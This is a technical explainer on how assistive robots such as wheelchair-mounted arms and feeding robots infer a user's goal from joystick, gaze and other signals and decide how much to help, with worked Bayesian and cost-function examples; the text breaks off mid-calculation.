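# How assistive robots infer what their users want and act on it

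## What an assistive robot needs to know about its user

An assistive robot helps a person with an impairment do what they have chosen to do, or regain the ability to do it. Examples include arms that attach to wheelchairs, machines that feed people, powered braces, artificial hands and wheeled robots that fetch things around a house. *Helping People Through Space and Time* (2022), a review of more than 200 papers, describes all of them as autonomous in action but subordinate in goal. Unlike a white cane, which the user moves entirely, an assistive robot makes some of the movements itself, toward an outcome the user has picked. The robot therefore needs a way to find out what that outcome is, and many users can give it only a few noisy signals, such as a nudge of a joystick, a turn of the head or a breath into a tube.

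### The machines and the people who use them

Kinova's JACO, a typical wheelchair-mounted arm, has six joints and a gripper, and usually takes commands from the same joystick that drives the chair. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) put the number of JACO users at over 150 and interviewed three people who operated one every day at home. Long-term users mostly use the arm for drinking, preparing meals and eating, according to interviews cited in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Kane Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

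Feeding robots do one job, which is to bring food to the user's mouth. The Obi, a commercial table-top arm with a set of bowls, scoops up food and moves it along a path that someone has programmed by hand. Research systems put a utensil on a more capable arm. For *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) took one into the homes of two people. One was a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who can barely move his head and neck, so the robot has to place fruit inside his mouth. The other was a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis who prefers to take it from just outside hers.

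Some assistive robots are worn. *Development of human-collaborative robots to perform daily tasks* describes HAL, a powered suit that moves with its wearer according to the wearer's movement intentions and physiological state. Exoskeletons are also used in stroke therapy. A survey by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, lists one for the arm that combines brain and muscle signals with the robot's own assistance while the patient practises grasping and pointing. Prosthetic hands also commonly take their commands from muscle signals. Beckerle, Salvietti and colleagues (2017) report in *A Human–Robot Interaction Perspective on Assistive and Rehabilitation Robotics* that these signals change distinctly over days and weeks of use. The hand also gives its wearer no sense of touch, which they consider probably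 one of the main reasons people stop wearing it.

In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) lent a man with clinically complete quadriplegia a Stretch, a robot with a wheeled base, an arm and a gripper. He was 39 and had injured his spinal cord 19 years earlier. Fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm picked up the faint muscle activity that remained when he tried to move his wrists. Over twelve days at home he used the robot to drink from a cup, fetch an energy drink from another room, wipe surfaces and photograph his aquarium.

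### Why a joystick is not enough

Placing a gripper means controlling three degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement, for its position and three for its orientation. A seventh opens or closes the fingers. A joystick controls two or three of these at a time, and many users cannot operate an ordinary one. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists as substitutes tongue joysticks, head trackers, eye trackers, and sip-and-puff switches, which respond to breath. A sip-and-puff switch offers just two inputs, inhale and exhale (*Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface*, 2020).

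The standard solution is modal control. The designer divides the arm's movements into groups called modes, and the user switches between them. The same push of the stick might slide the hand forward in one mode and tilt the wrist in another. With a three-axis joystick, seven degrees of freedom need at least three modes. The two-axis joystick in Kane Styler and colleagues' study needed four, and a sip-and-puff switch, which has one axis with two directions, would need seven. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), Henry, a non-speaking man with quadriplegia, steered a mobile robot with his head and switched between driving, arm and wrist modes with patterns of single, double, triple and long clicks.

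In an example from Tao and colleagues, a user putting a book on a shelf moves and turns the robot's hand to line it up with the book, closes the gripper, moves and turns the hand again to line the book up with the shelf, and opens the gripper. Each step may need a different mode, and the user has to remember which one is active. If the wrong mode is active, a correct command produces the wrong movement, which *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* calls a mode error.

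Herlant and colleagues had six able-bodied volunteers use a Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. The volunteers spent 17.4% of the time changing modes while the arm stood still, and they got no significantly faster at switching over about half an hour and more than a hundred switches. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), eleven non-disabled people in their twenties averaged 111.9 seconds, 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses on kitchen tasks such as moving a banana to a bowl.

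Those volunteers were young and had full use of their hands, so their figures probably understate the difficulty. Actual users describe worse problems. JACO owners told Herlant and colleagues that eating took too many movements, and that they often gave up and left it to their caregivers. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an earlier interview in which an expert user said it took up to 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth. In a study by Kane Styler and colleagues, twelve power-wheelchair users tried to open a kitchen cabinet by joystick and succeeded only 39% of the time. A cabinet door swings in an arc, so users have to coordinate sliding and turning the robot's hand. Several participants avoided the wrist mode altogether, and the door bounced back.

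Better control modes can remove some of the user's burden without the robot having to guess what the user wants. Wang and colleagues redefined the axes so that the user points the gripper and then drives it in that direction, and average task time fell to 76.8 seconds. Users still had to steer the gripper the whole way and switch modes 7.4 times per task.

### Sharing the controls

A more ambitious remedy is to let the robot supply some of the movement. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly through a joystick or another interface. In shared autonomy, also called shared control, the user's commands and the robot's own actions together produce the movement, and a rule called arbitration sets how much weight each gets.

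Shared control is older than assistive robotics. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites, as early work on shared-control teleoperation, Raymond Goertz's 1963 account of manipulators that let operators handle radioactive material from a safe distance. The term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a history by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues. Engineers there were designing space systems that observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task and took suitable control actions. The term "shared autonomy" followed in the early 1990s with ROTEX, a German space robot that used its own sensors to make fine adjustments such as turning a shaft.

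Space engineers wanted such help because signals arrived late and operators could not see well enough to steer directly. Someone using a sip-and-puff switch is limited instead by how much they can convey through the controls, but the same kind of help applies. Researchers working on assistive arms and wheelchairs adopted it, and assistive robotics is now the largest single application of shared control, accounting for 49 of the 195 papers on the subject that Hagenow and colleagues collected from three leading robotics venues for 2020 to 2024.

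### Goal, manner, timing and amount of help

A robot that adds its own movements needs to know what its user wants, because it can add the wrong ones. A user's intent, as used here, is their goal, meaning the outcome they want at the moment, together with the preferences that apply to it about how to reach it. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) observes that the goal of a physical task is often objective, while people differ over how they want the task done. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which studied people with severe paralysis, singles out preferences about how fast the robot moves, how often it announces what it is doing and how far from the user it stops. Users also have preferences about timing and the amount of help. The general problem of getting a machine to pursue what the people it serves want is called value alignment.

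Mistakes about the goal are the easiest to see. The man in Yang and colleagues' study could name an object aloud and have the robot line up its arm with it. When he tried to put a lid on a cup, the vision system mistook the two-coloured cup for the lid. That error partly explains why the attempt took 1.25 minutes longer than steering by hand. In later sessions he learned to place objects in the camera's view and to use more specific phrases.

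A robot can also pursue the right goal in the wrong way. Kane Styler and colleagues cite an experiment by Gervasi and colleagues in which a fast robot finished the task sooner but made its users feel unsafe. That is a serious problem for someone who cannot lean away from an approaching robot arm.

A feeding robot needs to know when its user wants the next bite. Padmanabha and colleagues' robot estimated this from head movements and throat vibrations. Of 15 volunteers without impairments, 13 found its timing appropriate during conversation, but one felt the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". The woman with multiple sclerosis said it "drives me crazy" when her caregivers offer a bite while she is talking to somebody, and she rated the robot's timing well above theirs.

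Users disagree most about how much help they want. In a study by Kane Styler and colleagues, participants steered a robot arm roughly into place, then tapped a touchscreen to let the robot finish the fine movement. This raised success on several difficult steps and reduced the workload participants reported. Yet six preferred it, five preferred the plain joystick and one liked both. Those who chose the joystick mentioned control and flexibility, and some simply wanted to beat the machine. Participants always used the assisted mode first, so practice may have made the joystick seem slightly better, but that alone probably doesn't explain the even split. A robot that took over whenever it could do better would have annoyed many of these participants. Beckerle and colleagues ask that the robot never take control against the user's wishes, except for safety.

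Asking users what they want is often the right approach, and several of these systems take spoken or tapped commands. But Javdani and colleagues point out that many goals lie on a continuum, such as where to set down a glass or how large a bite to cut, and that earlier studies found collaboration less effective when people had to state everything explicitly. The robot can also use the information users already give with each push of the stick.

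### A cup, a box of tissues and a hidden goal

For example, a robot's hand is at (0,0) on a table seen from above, with distances in decimetres (1 decimetre is 10 cm). A cup is ahead and to the left at (−3,4), and a box of tissues is ahead and to the right at (3,4). Each is 5 decimetres from the hand, and they are 6 decimetres apart. The user wants a tissue. The robot has only a list of two possible goals, cup and tissue, so it starts with a probability of one half for each. These probabilities are the robot's belief.

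A robot can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the user's goal after each observation. It multiplies each goal's old probability by the chance that a person with that goal would have done what the user just did. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose a tissue and a cup each start with a probability of 0.5. People who want the tissue push the stick right 8 times in 10 and left twice, and people who want the cup do the reverse. If the user pushes right, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the tissue and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the cup, so the tissue's new probability is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A second push to the right raises it to about 0.94. If a tremor then sends the stick left, the probability drops only to 0.8, because the earlier pushes still count. A push straight ahead changes nothing if it is equally likely for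 either goal.

The figure of 8 in 10 is invented, but every system of this kind needs some assumption in its place about how a person with a given goal would act. This assumption is called a user model. If it is wrong, the robot's belief about the person's goal will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

To choose a movement, the robot needs a cost function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, with lower numbers for better ones. The simplest adds one for every time step until the hand reaches the target. Javdani and colleagues use a slightly richer one for their robot arm. The cost per time step is constant while the hand is far from the target, and within a set distance it shrinks in proportion to the distance that remains. They chose this shape because they had watched users move fast across open space and slow down to line up the hand. The cost depends on the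 user's goal. When the hand is at the tissue box, the remaining cost is zero if the user wants a tissue, but not if the user wants the cup 6 decimetres away.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the cost. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the hand got there. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the lowest expected total cost from that point on. If the robot knew that the user wanted a tissue, the best policy would be to head straight for (3,4). At one decimetre per step and a cost of one unit per step, the total cost would be 5.

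But the robot does not know the user's goal. When part of the state is hidden, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In Javdani and colleagues' version, the robot knows the positions of the hand and the objects, and only the user's goal is hidden. At each step the user moves the stick, and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule and adds a movement of its own. Its policy therefore has to pick an action for every combination of belief and hand position. If the robot carried the hand all the way to the cup before discovering its mistake, it would travel 5 + 6 = 11 decimetres instead of 5. With continuous positions and movements, the exact best policy is generally infeasible to compute, so working systems approximate it.

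Such a model greatly simplifies its user. Javdani and colleagues assume that the goal stays the same throughout and that the person steers as if the robot were not helping. They allow for a change of mind about where to grip an object, which Herlant and colleagues saw happen mid-movement, but not for a switch from the tissues to the cup. The hidden part of the state doesn't include preferences, which enter, if at all, through the designer's choices about the cost function. For example, the penalty in Javdani and colleagues' function shrinks near the target, so the robot's help fades near the end and the user can make the final adjustment. A user who would rather have the robot finish the job can't tell it so by moving the stick.

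## Inferring a goal from a person's movements

In the example of the cup and the tissues, the robot assumed that people push towards the object they want 8 times in 10, which was an invented figure. A working system needs a user model that gives such a figure for any position of the hand and any layout of the table. With such a model, the robot can repeat the Bayesian update as the user steers. Javdani and colleagues' system does so 50 times a second.

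The list of goals usually comes from a camera. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, fitted cylinders, spheres and boxes to depth-camera images of 30 household objects, and used the shapes to work out how a gripper could hold each object. A Kinova arm then grasped, lifted and held the object in 82% of 50 trials. Javdani and colleagues treat all the possible grips on an object, such as 16 for a ball, as a single goal, so their system allows for a change of grip. The update only covers goals on the list, and recognising others takes different methods.

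### The nearest goal and the path so far

In the crudest user model, people probably want whatever is closest to the robot's hand. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this amnesic prediction because it uses only the hand's current position. When the hand has moved from (0,0) to (1,2) on the example table, it is 2.83 decimetres from the tissues and 4.47 from the cup, so the rule correctly picks the tissues.

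The rule works here only because both objects were equally far from the starting point. If the cup stood at (−1,2), it would be 2 decimetres from the hand, and the rule would pick the cup. But the hand has travelled 2.24 decimetres and come only 0.24 closer to the cup, which would be unusual for someone reaching for it. Dragan and Srinivasa built their user study around this kind of case. Eight people steered a robot arm with their own body movements, and the target was always the farther of two objects, so a nearest-goal rule guessed wrong at the start of every trial.

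The robot can instead compare the person's path so far with the paths people would be likely to take to each goal. To do this, it needs a probability for every path.

### Why probability falls exponentially with cost

People tend to choose short, easy paths, but they don't steer perfectly. Suppose a designer scores each path, for example by its length, and knows only the average score of the paths people take to a given goal. Many probability distributions over paths fit that average. The maximum-entropy principle is to choose the most spread-out of these, because any other would add assumptions the designer has no grounds for.

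Entropy measures this spread. If p(ξ) is the probability of path ξ and C(ξ) is its cost, the entropy is −Σ p(ξ) ln p(ξ). The task is to maximise it while the average cost stays fixed and the probabilities add up to one. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, β for the average cost and λ for the sum, and sets the derivative for each path to zero:

−ln p(ξ) − 1 − λ − β C(ξ) = 0

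Solving for p(ξ), and writing ∝ for "is proportional to", gives

p(ξ) ∝ exp(−β C(ξ))

With β = 1, each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. A larger β describes a person whose paths stay closer to the best one. As a second justification, Javdani and colleagues cite Ziebart's finding that a model of this form minimises the worst-case loss in predicting what the person will do.

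The robot has to judge an unfinished path, though. For each goal, it needs the total probability of all the complete paths that begin with the stretch it has already seen. Adding these up exactly takes too long for an arm with many joints, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by its cheapest path and a correction factor. With a quadratic cost function the correction is the same for every goal and drops out. This leaves

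P(path so far | goal) ∝ exp(−β × detour)

where the detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest cost from here to the goal, minus the cheapest cost from the start to the goal. A goal therefore loses probability as the route through the current point grows longer than the best route to it.

If we use length as the cost and ignore the correction, the route to the tissues through (1,2) on the example table is 2.236 + 2.828 = 5.064 decimetres long, a detour of about 0.06 from the direct route of 5. With the cup back at (−3,4), the route to it through (1,2) is 2.236 + 4.472 = 6.708 decimetres, a detour of about 1.71. With β = 1 per decimetre, the weights are exp(−0.06) = 0.94 for the tissues and exp(−1.71) = 0.18 for the cup. If both goals started out equally likely, the tissues now have a probability of 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.18), or 84%. With the cup at (−1,2), where the nearest-goal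 rule failed, the same calculation gives the tissues a probability of 87%.

The term "path-based" slightly overstates how much of the path the method uses. When the cost function is the same for all goals, as it is here, the stretch already travelled adds the same amount to every detour and cancels out. Only the starting and current points affect the comparison, so a wobbly route to (1,2) leads to the same belief as a straight one.

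### How much depends on the assumed precision

The 84% also depends on β, which the example set to 1 without justification. If the designer assumes the user is three times as precise, the same movement gives the tissues a probability of 99%. If the designer assumes the user is one fifth as precise, the probability is 58%. Jain's system compares the two most likely goals, and with its thresholds the robot would provide its maximum help at 99% and none at 58%.

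Assuming the wrong precision is particularly dangerous when the user has tremor or spasticity, an involuntary tightening of the muscles. Suppose someone wants a tissue, but a spasm carries their hand to (−1,2). This is the mirror image of the earlier case, so a robot that assumes high precision now assigns a 99% probability to the cup. A robot that assumes low precision assigns the cup only 58% and can recover quickly, but it also learns slowly from deliberate movements.

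Lowering β also only helps with errors that scatter in all directions. If spasticity pulls nearly every push to the left, the errors do not average out, and the robot will drift towards the cup at any value of β, though more slowly at a low one. Correcting this would require a user model that includes the pull.

### When the robot's own movement counts as evidence

Once the robot starts to help, the position of the hand no longer depends on the user alone. Suppose a stray twitch of the stick shifts the robot's belief slightly towards the tissues, and the robot carries the hand 2 decimetres straight towards them while the user does nothing. The detour to the tissues is zero and the detour to the cup is 1.84 decimetres, so a rule that compares only the start with the current position now gives the tissues a probability of 86%. The robot's own movement has made it more confident in its guess,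 and it may help more strongly as a result.

Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the user's inputs. They score each push of the stick from wherever the hand actually is:

P(push | position, goal) = exp(V − Q)

Here V is the lowest possible cost from that position to the goal, and Q is the cost if the user makes this push first and then continues in the best way. The robot multiplies the scores for all the pushes so far. On the example table, if the user pushes the hand one decimetre straight towards the tissues, the probability that the tissues are the goal rises from 50% to 69%. If the robot makes the same movement unprompted, the probability stays at 50%.

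The remedy is not quite complete, because Javdani and colleagues' cost function penalizes time spent near a target only lightly. The belief therefore shifts towards a goal when the hand stays near it, even if the robot brought the hand there. That is often reasonable, since a user who wanted something else would push away, but a user who needs several seconds to push might not manage it in time.

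### Allowing for a change of mind

All these calculations assume that the goal stays fixed, so the odds in favour of one goal can grow far too large. Suppose again that people push towards their goal 8 times in 10. After ten pushes to the right, the odds in favour of the tissues exceed a million to one. If the user then decides to have a drink first, it takes ten pushes to the left to return the odds to even.

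Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, let the goal change. Before each new observation, their filter moves a tenth of each goal's probability to the other goals. Then it multiplies by the likelihood of every cue:

new belief in g ∝ P(cue 1 | g) × P(cue 2 | g) × … × Σ P(g | g′) × old belief in g′

The sum runs over all the goals g′ that the user might have had a moment ago. "Recursive" means that each update needs only the previous belief, not the whole history. With this change, ten pushes to the right raise the belief that the user wants the tissues to 96% and no higher, and two pushes to the left cut it to 28%. The drawback is that the belief also falls when steps carry no information. Five pushes straight ahead, for example, lower it from 96% to 65%.

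Jain and Argall tested two versions of the filter. The simpler one used only the distance between the hand and each goal. The fuller one also compared the direction of the user's commands, averaged over two seconds, with the direction an automatic controller would steer to reach each goal. The same exponential formula turns the comparison into a probability, with β as an adjustable "rationality index". The filter can use further cues, such as gaze, but it assumes that all cues are independent given the goal. This assumption is doubtful for distance and direction, because a hand that someone has been steering towards the tissues will also be near them, so the filter may count the same evidence twice. Distance also includes movement caused by the robot, so the robot's own movement towards a goal can make that goal seem more likely, a problem that Javdani and colleagues tried to remove.

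Twelve able-bodied novices aged 19 to 35 took part in two studies. In the first, they watched a robot arm replay 30 movements that an expert had recorded by joystick. Each scene had two to four possible targets, and participants named the target aloud or said "not sure". In eight of the movements, the expert switched targets partway. Participants were often unsure, but they were right more often than wrong. The fuller filter was correct more of the time than they were, but it had the expert's joystick commands as well, while participants saw only the arm.

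In the second study, the same people steered the arm through four tasks, including one with pouring and placing, and deliberately changed their goal in one extra trial per task. The study compared four methods of inferring the goal during each trial. The nearest-goal rule was correct significantly less of the time than the others and typically identified the right object only at the end. When goals stayed fixed, the path-based method did slightly, but not significantly, better than the fuller filter. When goals changed, the path-based method often assigned high probabilities to the wrong object, and it did significantly worse than the fuller filter on a measure that penalises confident mistakes (p < 0.01).

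Participants finished faster and switched modes less often with help from either version of the filter than when steering unaided (p < 0.001), and they were faster with the fuller version than with the simpler one (p < 0.05). But they always steered unaided first, then used the simpler filter, then the fuller one, so practice may explain part of both gains.

Jain's dissertation extended the work to 24 people without motor impairments and six people with them: four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a joystick and half used a sip-and-puff switch. For each person, Jain chose the value of β that best predicted their known goals in a training task. A person's own value gave significantly better predictions than other participants' values (p < 0.001), which is good evidence that one setting does not suit everyone.

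Jain had expected goals to be much harder to infer from the sip-and-puff switch, which carries less information, but for the impaired participants the joystick often proved harder. Jain suggests that limited hand movement or tremor made the joystick signals noisier. Only three impaired people used each device, so this is just a hint, but it is plausible because an interface that lets people express more can also pick up more unintended movement.

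### What the eyes add

No filter can recover information that the user's commands don't contain, and modal control removes a lot of information from those commands. Suppose the user of the example arm can move it forwards or sideways but not both at once, and starts with forwards. By (0,4) the hand has travelled 4 decimetres, but the detour is 2 decimetres for both objects, so the belief in each is still 50%. This can happen even if the user knows what they want and is steering as efficiently as the controls allow. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, found that modal control made goal-based assistance less efficient for this kind of reason.

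Gaze can reveal the goal sooner. People look ahead to gather the information they need to plan a movement, then keep watching to supervise it, as the review *Gaze-based intention estimation* explains. In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni (2021) predicted goals better from natural gaze than from the user's control inputs. They used hidden Markov models, which treat the goal as an unseen state behind a sequence of glances. Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021) used similar models for a simulated task in *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, and their predictions remained reliable for new users and new arrangements of objects.

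People can also use gaze as a deliberate command. In *Gaze-based, Context-aware Robotic System for Assisted Reaching and Grasping* (Shafti, Orlov and Faisal, 2018), users looked at an object and the robot helped them reach it, grasp it and use it with other objects. In tests with eight people, the system located the point of gaze in three dimensions with an average error of 4.68 cm. Five people then tried the whole system, which completed every reach to a gaze point, 96% of pick-and-place tasks and 76% of pick-and-pour tasks. An error of nearly 5 cm is harmless when the cup and tissues are 60 cm apart, but it could easily make the robot select the wrong one of two pill bottles standing side by side.

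Even with perfect tracking, a look can mean several things. Someone may look at a cup because they want it or because they are afraid of knocking it over. *Intent at a Glance* (2026) describes inference from gaze as inherently ambiguous and uses the context of the scene to interpret it. People also change where they look once they know the robot is responding. Participants in *ASHA* (2022), who directed a robot arm with their eyes, described looking past the target to pull the arm further over. One looked at the switch next to the correct one, so a user model built on natural gaze would have picked the wrong switch.

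It therefore makes sense to use gaze alongside the controls. In Aronson and Admoni's user study, combining the two improved assistance, while gaze alone was unreliable and led to poor help. *Control Input and Natural Gaze for Goal Prediction in Shared Control* explains that joystick input alone let the robot reliably give some help, but not in every direction of movement, and that an early prediction from gaze let it assist in all of them.

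### Bad plans and similar goals

The exponential user model treats every departure from the best path as noise, but people also make mistakes by carrying out a poor plan quite accurately. Someone who wants a tissue might steer the gripper to the box with its fingers closed, then back away to open them. Each backward push makes the robot less confident that the person wants a tissue, although the goal has not changed. A push in the wrong control mode can mislead the robot in the same way.

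Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, include planning in their model of the user. Their simulated person searches for a plan only up to a random limit, carries out the resulting partial plan, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The program keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that fit the observed actions. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the observed behaviour reaches the plan's end, so it doesn't have to work out a full plan for every possible goal in advance.

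In one puzzle, an agent collects keys to unlock doors and reach a coloured gem. In one run the agent sets off without a key it will need and has to go back for it. In another it wastes its first key and can never reach the gem. The program identified the right gem by the end of both runs, and across a range of puzzles it beat a method that assumed noisy but otherwise optimal behaviour, often with orders of magnitude less computation. Recognising a goal from a failed attempt would be valuable in an assistive robot, since that is when a user needs help. But these puzzles have discrete moves and known rules. A person steering a robotic arm with a weak hand may plan badly and move imprecisely at the same time, and the robot would have to tell the two apart.

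Even when the user moves correctly, the goal can remain unclear because the candidates are close together. If we add a phone at (4,4), one decimetre to the right of the tissues, then with the hand at (1,2) and β = 1, the tissues have a probability of 48%, the phone 43% and the cup 9%. The cup is unlikely, but the robot cannot yet choose between the other two. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, the goals were bites of food on a single plate. A system that waited to help until it was confident about one bite took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach its confidence threshold, and helped for only 31% of the time. Better inference could shorten such delays, but it cannot remove them while the best movements towards two goals are the same.

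### Learning the answer directly from data

A designer can also train a classifier, often a neural network, on recorded behaviour labelled with the correct goals, without building an explicit user model. The classifier maps sensor data directly to a probability for each goal. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) reviewed both approaches in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*. Neural networks can capture complicated relationships without anyone having to specify them, and they tend to be more accurate than basic Bayesian models. Bayesian methods depend heavily on the designer's assumptions and starting probabilities, but the designer can inspect those assumptions and change β if it is wrong.

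A classifier's assumptions about its users come from its training data, which is a serious weakness in assistive robotics because suitable data are scarce and people's movements differ widely. *Intention Reasoning for User Action Sequences* points out that methods for reading intentions from body posture generally assume intact physical abilities. A network trained on people with those abilities cannot be assumed to work for someone with cerebral palsy, and retraining it could require many recorded movements from a person who finds each one tiring. By contrast, Jain needed only one training task to adjust a single number. Trained decoders are common for muscle and brain signals because these signals have no obvious equivalent of a shortest path.

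Dragan and Srinivasa suggest combining the two approaches by feeding the probabilities from a path-based model into a trained predictor, along with other cues about the task. The path-based model would supply a reasonable first guess in an unfamiliar scene, and the training data would correct its recurring mistakes.

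## Deciding how much to help while the goal is uncertain

After a user steers the robot's hand from (0,0) to (1,2) on the example table, the robot gives the tissues a probability of 84% and the cup 16%. It still has to decide how to move. If it heads straight for the tissues, it will go to the wrong object about one time in six, but if it waits until it is nearly certain before helping, the user has to do most of the steering.

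### Blending two commands

A widely used approach is policy blending, which averages the user's command and the movement the robot would make on its own. Dragan and Srinivasa write it as

executed action = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's action

Here α sets the arbitration, from 0, where the hand follows the joystick, to 1, where the joystick has no effect. Suppose the user at (1,2) pushes straight ahead, in the direction (0, 1), while the robot would move towards the tissues, in the direction (0.71, 0.71). With α = 0.5 the hand moves by (0.35, 0.85), which is to the right of where the user pushed.

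Many older methods are blending with a particular choice of α. A system that takes over for the final grasp switches α from 0 to 1 near the object. A system that nudges the hand away from obstacles keeps α constant and uses the nudge as the robot's action.

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. In their experiment, they measured confidence by distance:

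confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance from the hand to the predicted goal and D is a cutoff. If the cutoff is 2 decimetres, confidence is zero until the hand comes within 2 decimetres of the goal, and it reaches 0.5 at 1 decimetre. They also suggest using the probability of the predicted goal, which would be 0.84 at (1,2). The choice matters, because the distance measure gives zero there.

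A robot can give very different amounts of help at the same level of confidence about the user's goal. Timid assistance keeps α, the robot's share of control, small even when the robot is confident, while aggressive assistance makes α large even when the robot is unsure. In the experiment's timid mode, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. The aggressive mode gave the robot control as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

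If the two commands cancel out and the hand stops, the user can get it moving again by pushing in another direction. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the only exception is when the robot directly opposes every possible push with exactly the strength needed to cancel it.

### How difficulty and mistakes change what people want

Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two modes in a study of eight students who steered a robot arm with their body movements. The target was within comfortable reach on easy tasks and at the limit of what the body-tracking interface could reach on hard ones. The experimenters told the robot the correct object in half the tasks. In the other half, the robot used the nearest-goal rule and headed for the wrong object until the student's input came closer to the right one. Each student tried both modes on all four kinds of task.

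Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and a wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid mode overall, but only because the robot was wrong half the time by design. When the robot predicted correctly, every participant finished hard tasks faster with the aggressive mode, and easy tasks took about the same time in both modes. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. The robot at (1,2), which assigns an 84% probability to the tissues, would be almost exactly at that threshold. The estimate is only a rough guide, since it comes from eight students and four kinds of task.

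Preferences mostly followed task times (r = 0.66). On easy tasks with a correct prediction, opinions were split. Some students chose the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movement in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering. When the robot set off towards the wrong object, participants quickly pushed against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control.

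These results may explain a disagreement between two earlier studies that Dragan and Srinivasa discuss. You and Hauser found that people using a simulated arm preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest. Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred to steer an assistive arm manually when grasping objects. Autonomy was much more efficient on You and Hauser's difficult planning problem, but in Kim and colleagues' study the manual and autonomous modes took similar amounts of time. Task difficulty is therefore a plausible explanation, but people who depend on a robot arm might also value control more than people trying out a simulation, however hard the task is.

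Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, a longer version of the work, that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

### Help that comes too late

Blending of this kind is usually a form of predict-then-act, in which the robot picks one likely goal and helps only towards it. On the example table, a robot with a cutoff of 2 decimetres gives no help at (0,0), which is 5 decimetres from both objects, or at (1,2), which is still 2.83 decimetres from the tissues.

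In Javdani and colleagues' feeding task, the system that took almost half a minute to start helping used this kind of blending. It missed the part where people most needed help, a difficult rotation near the start, when they had to turn the fork to point downwards before they could line it up with a bite. One participant said that "most of the hard work was done by me".

Some of the delay probably came from measuring confidence by distance. A rule based on the robot's belief might have started helping sooner. But any rule that waits until one goal is more likely than the others gives no help while the goals are equally likely, as they are at (0,0), even though both objects are ahead of the hand and moving forward would help with either.

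### Acting for all the goals at once

In Javdani and colleagues' POMDP, where only the user's goal is hidden, the robot needs a single policy with the lowest average cost over the goals. If b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g, that cost is

V*(b) = min over policies of Σ b(g) × (cost of the policy if the goal is g)

To get around the difficulty of computing this exactly, hindsight optimization swaps the order of the minimum and the average:

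V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) × (min over policies of the cost if the goal is g) = Σ b(g) V_g(x)

Here V_g(x) is the lowest cost of reaching goal g from the hand's current position x. The robot can now solve a separate, much easier problem for each goal, as if someone were about to reveal the true one. V_HS is never higher than V*, because choosing the best policy for each goal separately cannot give a higher cost than using one policy for all of them.

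To choose an action a after the user has given a command u, the robot averages over the goals in the same way:

Q_HS(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

Q_g is the cost of taking an action now and then doing the best thing for goal g. The robot picks the action with the lowest average Q_g across the possible goals.

Movement on the example table has a cost of one unit per decimetre, so V_g equals the distance to the goal in decimetres. At (0,0), the robot assigns equal probability to each object being the goal. A step of one decimetre straight ahead leaves the hand 4.24 decimetres from each object. A step of the same length towards the tissues leaves it 4 decimetres from the tissues and 4.82 from the cup, an average of 4.41. Moving straight ahead is therefore better, even though it leads directly to neither object.

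There is a quicker way to find the direction. The average cost falls fastest along the sum of the directions to the goals, each weighted by its probability:

0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0.8)

The sideways parts cancel and the forward parts add up, so the robot can help with no confidence in either goal. At (1,2), with 84% on the tissues, the sum is

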